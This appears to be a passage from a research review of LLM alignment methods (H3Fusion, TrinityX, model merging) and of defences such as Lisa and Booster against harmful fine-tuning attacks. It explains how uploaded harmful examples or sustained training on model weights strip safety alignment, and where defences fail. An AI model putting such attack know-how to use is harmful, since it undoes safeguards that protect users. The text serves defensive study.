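| Helpful model | 61.80 | 48.40 | 62.59 | 25.33 |
| Safe model | 58.40 | 35.60 | 63.81 | 28.87 |
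| Truthful model | 0.78 | 5.20 | 66.74 | 20.77 |
| RL-Focal's choice | 56.40 | 33.30 | 64.37 | 29.16 |

The truthful model wins less than 1% of comparisons, yet its average score is only about eight points below the best. Part of the reason is that its truthfulness score is the mean of two percentages, the share of answers that are truthful and the share that are informative. TruthfulQA counts non-answers as truthful, so a model that answered "I have no comment" to every question would be 100% truthful and 0% informative. It would score 50% on truthfulness and 0% on the other two measures, for an average of 16.7. If truthfulness were the product of the two shares instead, the model's average would be 0, which is still higher than the average for Llama-2 before alignment.

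RL-Focal's average is 0.29 points above the safe model's, and Tekin and colleagues give no margin of error. Using the best of the three models for each test, which means the helpful model for instructions and the truthful one for everything else, would have given an average of 41.1. The Decider, which does not see the text of the query, achieved about 2% of that possible gain over the safe model.

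### Data mixing, merging and other mixtures of experts

Training one model on all the data, as in H3Fusion's strongest baseline, is known as data mixing. Model merging starts instead from separately trained models, as H3Fusion does, but combines their weights into a model of the original size:

θ_merged = θ₀ + w₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + w₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + w₃(θ₃ − θ₀)

θ₀ stands for the weights of the starting model, θᵢ for its weights after training for aim i, and wᵢ for how strongly that training counts. Merging needs no further training, but changes made for different aims can interfere with one another.

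Yang and colleagues compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing data and found that merging generally balanced the three aims better. They also propose a new merging method, RESM. It breaks each model's changes to a layer into components, reweights them to reduce noise from the training data, and keeps 20–80% of them, with more kept in layers where most weights barely changed. RESM did 2–5% better than data mixing and 1–3% better than earlier merging methods. The study did not test H3Fusion, which belongs to neither group, so it doesn't show which approach is better. In its own paper, H3Fusion outperformed merging but required storing more than twice as many parameters.

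*Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) presents TrinityX, another mixture of experts, and compares it directly with H3Fusion. TrinityX adds a calibration step to make the routing more reliable. Using Llama-2 7B, Kashyap and colleagues report a win rate of 93.33% for TrinityX's expert module against 72.00% for H3Fusion, and an average of 48.38 against 27.15.

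Those H3Fusion figures exactly match the preprint's results for the version without the gating loss or regularization, which suggests that Kashyap and colleagues took them from the preprint and did not run H3Fusion themselves. Against the best version, the lead would be 17.4 points instead of 21.2. More than half of the lead comes from truthfulness, where TrinityX's module scored 75.00% and H3Fusion 39.85%. Anyone using H3Fusion's code has to train their own truthfulness judges, so different judges could explain part of that gap.

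Adding a gating loss in TrinityX raised truthfulness to 77.44% and slightly reduced the harmful score, but it lowered the win rate to 87.02% and the average by 1.2 points. The gating loss also lowered the win rate in H3Fusion, but the average rose.

A later system, AlignX, also calibrates its routing. In *When the Model Said ‘No Comment’, We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) report a 171.5% higher win rate, a 110.1% higher truthfulness score and 4.3% fewer safety violations. The increase in win rate must be relative, so it depends heavily on how weak the comparison was. AlignX still makes basic errors, such as predicting seven years of bad luck "due to mystical forces" in one published failure.

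H3Fusion's scores also provide little evidence about current models. Its 80% win rate is against text-davinci-003, a 2022 model that is now easy to beat, and more than a quarter of H3Fusion's answers to harmful prompts were still unsafe. Llama-2 7B is small and had no safety alignment before these experiments, so it is unclear how much the method would add to a larger model that already balances the three aims fairly well.

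The design also assumes that each prompt belongs to one category. The gating loss assigns each prompt to one expert, and each test scores it on one aim, but many real requests involve all three aims. When a user asked how to live in someone's house without their knowledge, H3Fusion first responded that this is illegal, then added that a squatter might go unnoticed for a while.

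## Defending aligned models against harmful fine-tuning

H3Fusion aligns a model before release, but later training can undo that alignment. Companies such as OpenAI run services where customers upload examples, and the company fine-tunes its own aligned model on them and hosts the result. If some of the examples pair harmful questions with harmful answers, the model may stop refusing harmful requests. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this on OpenAI's service in 2023 and also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken safety alignment.

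A survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, sets out the threat model, in which the customer chooses the data and the provider controls the training. The provider also has two datasets of harmful questions, one with safe answers and one with harmful answers. Many customers won't know that their data contain anything harmful. A malicious customer might want to get the provider into legal trouble, because the harmful answers come from the provider's server. The group has also shown that screening customers' data is not a sufficient defence.

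Tekin is a co-author of the survey and of the group's papers on Lisa, Booster and the "safety tax", all of which Huang led. Only the survey describes who did what. All its authors read separately and then worked out the framework together in several meetings. Huang collected and sorted the papers, and the others were responsible for checking the sorting. Tekin therefore helped develop the survey's framework, but there is no basis for crediting Tekin with a particular idea in Lisa or Booster.

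### When a defence can act

The survey sorts defences mainly by when they act.

| Stage | What the provider does | Examples | When the provider pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Trains the model to resist later harmful training | Vaccine, Booster | Once |
| Fine-tuning | Changes how the model learns from the customer's data | Lisa, VLGuard | For every customer |
| After fine-tuning | Repairs the finished model | Antidote, Safe LoRA | For every customer |

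The current version adds a fourth group of defences, which filter harmful text out of the model's original training data. Huang and colleagues decline to say which defences work best against which attacks, because the papers on these defences use different attacks and datasets.

The group measures a defence by the harmful score and by accuracy on the customer's task. In the group's check, the classifier used to compute the harmful score missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones, so differences of a point or two near zero mean little.

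### Lisa

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defends the model while it learns from the customer's data. It starts from the idea of alternating between training steps on the provider's safety data and steps on the customer's data. This works well only if the safety data get a large share of the steps. The harmful score was 37.3% with 900 of every 1,000 steps on safety data, but 48.4% with 100, not far below the 51.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Steps on safety data do nothing for the customer's task, so a provider would prefer to run fewer of them.

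The researchers put the failure down to drift. During 900 steps on customer data, the weights move a long way towards whatever suits that data, and 100 steps on safety data can't bring them back. Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving away from where the previous phase ended. Each round t has two phases:

w̃ₜ₊₁ = the w that minimises f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

wₜ₊₁ = the w that minimises g(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

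Here w is the model's weights, f(w) is the loss on the safety data, and g(w) is the loss on the customer's data. The safety phase ends with weights w̃ₜ₊₁, and the customer phase ends with weights wₜ₊₁. The last term in each line is the squared distance from the weights at the end of the previous phase, and ρ sets how heavily it counts.

Huang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges if ρ is large enough. They assume that each phase fully minimises its objective, but in practice the phases stop after 100 and 900 steps. The proof also allows the two phases to converge to different weights, so it doesn't guarantee a single model that does well on both datasets.

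In the main experiment, they aligned Llama-2 7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 customer examples, 10% of them harmful. The customer's task, SST2, was to label film reviews as positive or negative.

| Method | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.6 | 94.95 |
| Vaccine | 52.7 | 94.27 |
| VLGuard, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data | 43.9 | 95.18 |
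| Alternation without the penalty | 49.0 | 95.18 |
| Penalty without the safety data | 32.3 | 87.27 |
| Lisa | 40.2 | 94.84 |

The model's harmful score was already 33.9% before it was fine-tuned on the customer's data, so Lisa prevented about two thirds of the increase. Most of this effect came from the penalty. Used alone, the penalty gave the lowest harmful score in the table, but it kept the model so close to its starting point that the model learned the task less well. Adding the safety data restored the accuracy but raised the harmful score somewhat.

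Another experiment in the paper, apparently with the same settings, gave harmful scores of 46.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 37.3% for Lisa. The benefit on this task is therefore roughly 9 to 11 points. On GSM8K's maths problems, Lisa lowered Llama-2 7B's harmful score from 52.3% to 36.8%, but accuracy also fell from 22.1% to 17.9%. With Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 24.3% to 28.0%.

Lisa made training 8.3% slower and used about 3 GB more graphics memory. This overhead is small for one job, but it recurs for every customer, which Huang and colleagues name as the main limitation. They also tested Lisa only with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, while commercial developers often use reinforcement learning as well to align their models.

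### Booster

Booster, which the group presented as a talk at the ICLR conference in 2025, changes the alignment stage instead. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, observe that each training step on harmful data lowers the model's harmful loss, meaning its loss on harmful answers. The lower this loss, the more probable the model considers such answers. Booster tries to make the first such step achieve as little as possible. During alignment it minimises

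f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

As before, f(w) is the loss on safety data. The harmful loss h(w) is measured on the provider's own harmful examples, and its gradient ∇h(w) is the direction in which it rises fastest. Subtracting α times the normalised gradient simulates one harmful training step of length α. The bracketed term is how much that step would reduce the harmful loss, and λ sets the weight given to that reduction. For example, if the step would reduce the harmful loss from 1.7 to 1.5, the default λ of 5 would add a penalty of 1.

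An exact solution would need second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model, so the researchers ignore them. Each training step then requires three gradients: one on safety data, one on harmful data, and one on the same harmful data after the simulated step.

The default test again used Llama-2 7B with 10% harmful data, but only 1,000 customer examples (700 for AlpacaEval) and a different set of safety examples. The model started out much safer than in the Lisa paper, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. Each cell below gives the harmful score, then the task accuracy, both in per cent.

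| Customer's task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 33.7 / 93.1 | 23.7 / 92.3 | 8.3 / 93.2 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 30.7 / 85.9 | 16.8 / 83.2 | 7.1 / 87.2 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 23.2 / 16.1 | 10.0 / 11.8 | 9.5 / 18.1 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 40.7 / 45.7 | 14.3 / 41.4 | 36.7 / 45.2 |

The GSM8K row comes from the paper's appendix. The main comparison gives lower harmful scores for that task: 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, 5.1% for Lisa and 6.4% for Booster. The 14.8% figure is the same as the appendix result for 5% harmful data, so at least part of the main comparison may not have used 10%.

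Booster had higher task accuracy than Lisa on all four tasks. It was also much safer on the two classification tasks, but it barely helped on AlpacaEval, the task closest to ordinary chatbot use. Their average harmful scores across the tasks were nearly equal, at 15.4% for Booster and 16.2% for Lisa.

Longer training may explain the AlpacaEval result, since that run took about 7,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for the others. Booster also weakened on SST2 when the customer supplied more data, which meant more steps and more harmful examples. Its harmful score rose from 8.3% with 1,000 examples to 50.9% with 2,500, about the same as Lisa's 51.5%. On GSM8K with 2,000 examples, Booster reached 38.5% while Lisa stayed at 9.8%.

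Because Booster and Lisa act at different stages, a provider can use both. Together they kept the harmful score at 2.0% on GSM8K with 2,000 examples. Accuracy was 16.1%, the same as for Lisa alone and about five points below Booster alone. With Gemma2-9B and 1,000 examples, the combination had a harmful score of 1.1% and an accuracy of 61.1%, both better than either method alone.

Booster increased alignment time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours and memory use by 8.5 GB, but it adds no computation to later fine-tuning. Only 50 harmful examples were enough for a harmful score of 5.1%, though with 20 the score was 54.0%.

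The defence is very sensitive to its settings. Increasing λ from 20 to 100 raised the harmful score from 5.2% to 77.2%, far worse than with no defence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings vary by task, but a provider has to choose them before knowing what customers will want.

They also report that the harmful loss was 3.92 after ordinary alignment but only 1.74 after Booster, close to its value before alignment, which they call strange. By this measure, Booster leaves harmful answers fairly probable and relies on the loss falling slowly from there, which offers little protection if an attacker can keep training.

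### What safety training costs a reasoning model

Both defences depend on safety training, which has its own drawback. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it in large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 1,000 safety examples in one of two styles. SafeChain examples contain long reasoning before the refusal. DirectRefusal examples, which the group made for the study, all contain the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

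| Model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The accuracy is an average over a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of maths problems (MATH500) and GPQA's science questions. Reasoning training made the model much better at these tests but much less safe. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training.

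Results from two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model complicate the idea of a trade-off. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by only one point and reduced its harmful score from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because the SafeChain examples, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled what this model already produced. After the same training, LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA, and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

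It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from safety training itself. DirectRefusal teaches a model to stop thinking after one sentence, which would probably hurt its reasoning even if the training questions were harmless. A control model trained on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include one. The researchers also tested only supervised fine-tuning and leave open whether reinforcement learning has the same effect.

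Comparisons of task accuracy can miss some of the accuracy lost to safety training. The Booster paper compares Booster with a model that has already had ordinary safety alignment, so its figures leave out any loss from that alignment. The Lisa paper includes a model with no alignment. Mistral-7B scored 34.6% on GSM8K without alignment, 24.3% with it, and 28.0% with Lisa. Neither paper tested a reasoning model. Lisa could reduce a reasoning model's accuracy more than Booster would, because it repeats safety training in every customer's fine-tuning job.

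Later work tries to lower the safety tax, which *SAVeR²* (2026) defines as the drop in reasoning performance after safety alignment. Its method starts with supervised training on safety reasoning, selects moderately difficult examples, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another approach, which freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse.

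### Independent tests and newer methods

Defences are difficult to compare across papers. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) found that over 60% of 24 defences from the previous year had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. They built a common benchmark and tested Lisa on seven tasks with 0%, 5% and 30% harmful data. Lisa did relatively well at 30% and less well when the data were harmless.

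*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares Booster, Vaccine and a hybrid of the two. All three models refused every harmful prompt before the attack. Afterwards, the Booster model refused 50% and the Vaccine model 30%, which supports Booster's lead over Vaccine. The hybrid refused less often than Booster alone, although in Huang's own tests adding Vaccine to Booster had lowered the average harmful score by about four points. Results varied between alignment runs, so small differences are not reliable.

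In the most demanding test, reported in *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences, including Booster, to four models. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (passes through the data) at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it began. With Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defence prepares for a limited attack, which in Booster's case is a single simulated step, and that nothing maintains the protection once training goes further.

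Their attacker has the model's weights and can train for as long as it likes on purely harmful data. Booster's paper assumes that a provider controls the training and that the customer's data are mostly harmless, so this test is harsher than the situation Booster was designed for. They also tuned the settings of four of the defences but took the final checkpoint for Booster, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, the rise to 50.9% in Booster's own experiments, where the provider controlled the training, follows the same pattern.

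Huang's group has responded to an earlier critique of this kind. In 2024 Qi and colleagues reported that two other alignment-stage defences, RepNoise and TAR, could fail after small changes to the attack. The Booster paper calls these "corner attack cases" and argues that research on such defences is still necessary. The survey calls the critique's claims "very controversial" but gives no specific objection. Neither reply offers new evidence that the defences last. The Lisa paper concedes more, stating that an alignment-stage defence alone is not enough, however robust the aligned model.

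Booster may also be less effective when the attack uses harmful data unlike the data used for the defence. In the Booster experiments, both sets of harmful examples came from the same dataset, BeaverTails, though the examples themselves were different. A provider can't count on customers' harmful data resembling its own. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), an independent survey, notes that most tests of alignment-stage defences share this limitation and warns that Booster needs careful tuning.

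Lisa and Booster have become standard baselines for newer defences, including those in *Antibody* (2026) and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). Some other recent methods, such as CTRAP, train the model so that harmful fine-tuning would ruin its general ability and leave an attacker with a useless model. They no longer try to stop the harmful learning itself. Antibody is closer to Booster. During alignment, it uses a similar penalty and trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. During fine-tuning, it gives different weights to the customer's examples. Like the combination of Booster and Lisa, it acts at both stages, so it also needs a provider that controls the customer's training.
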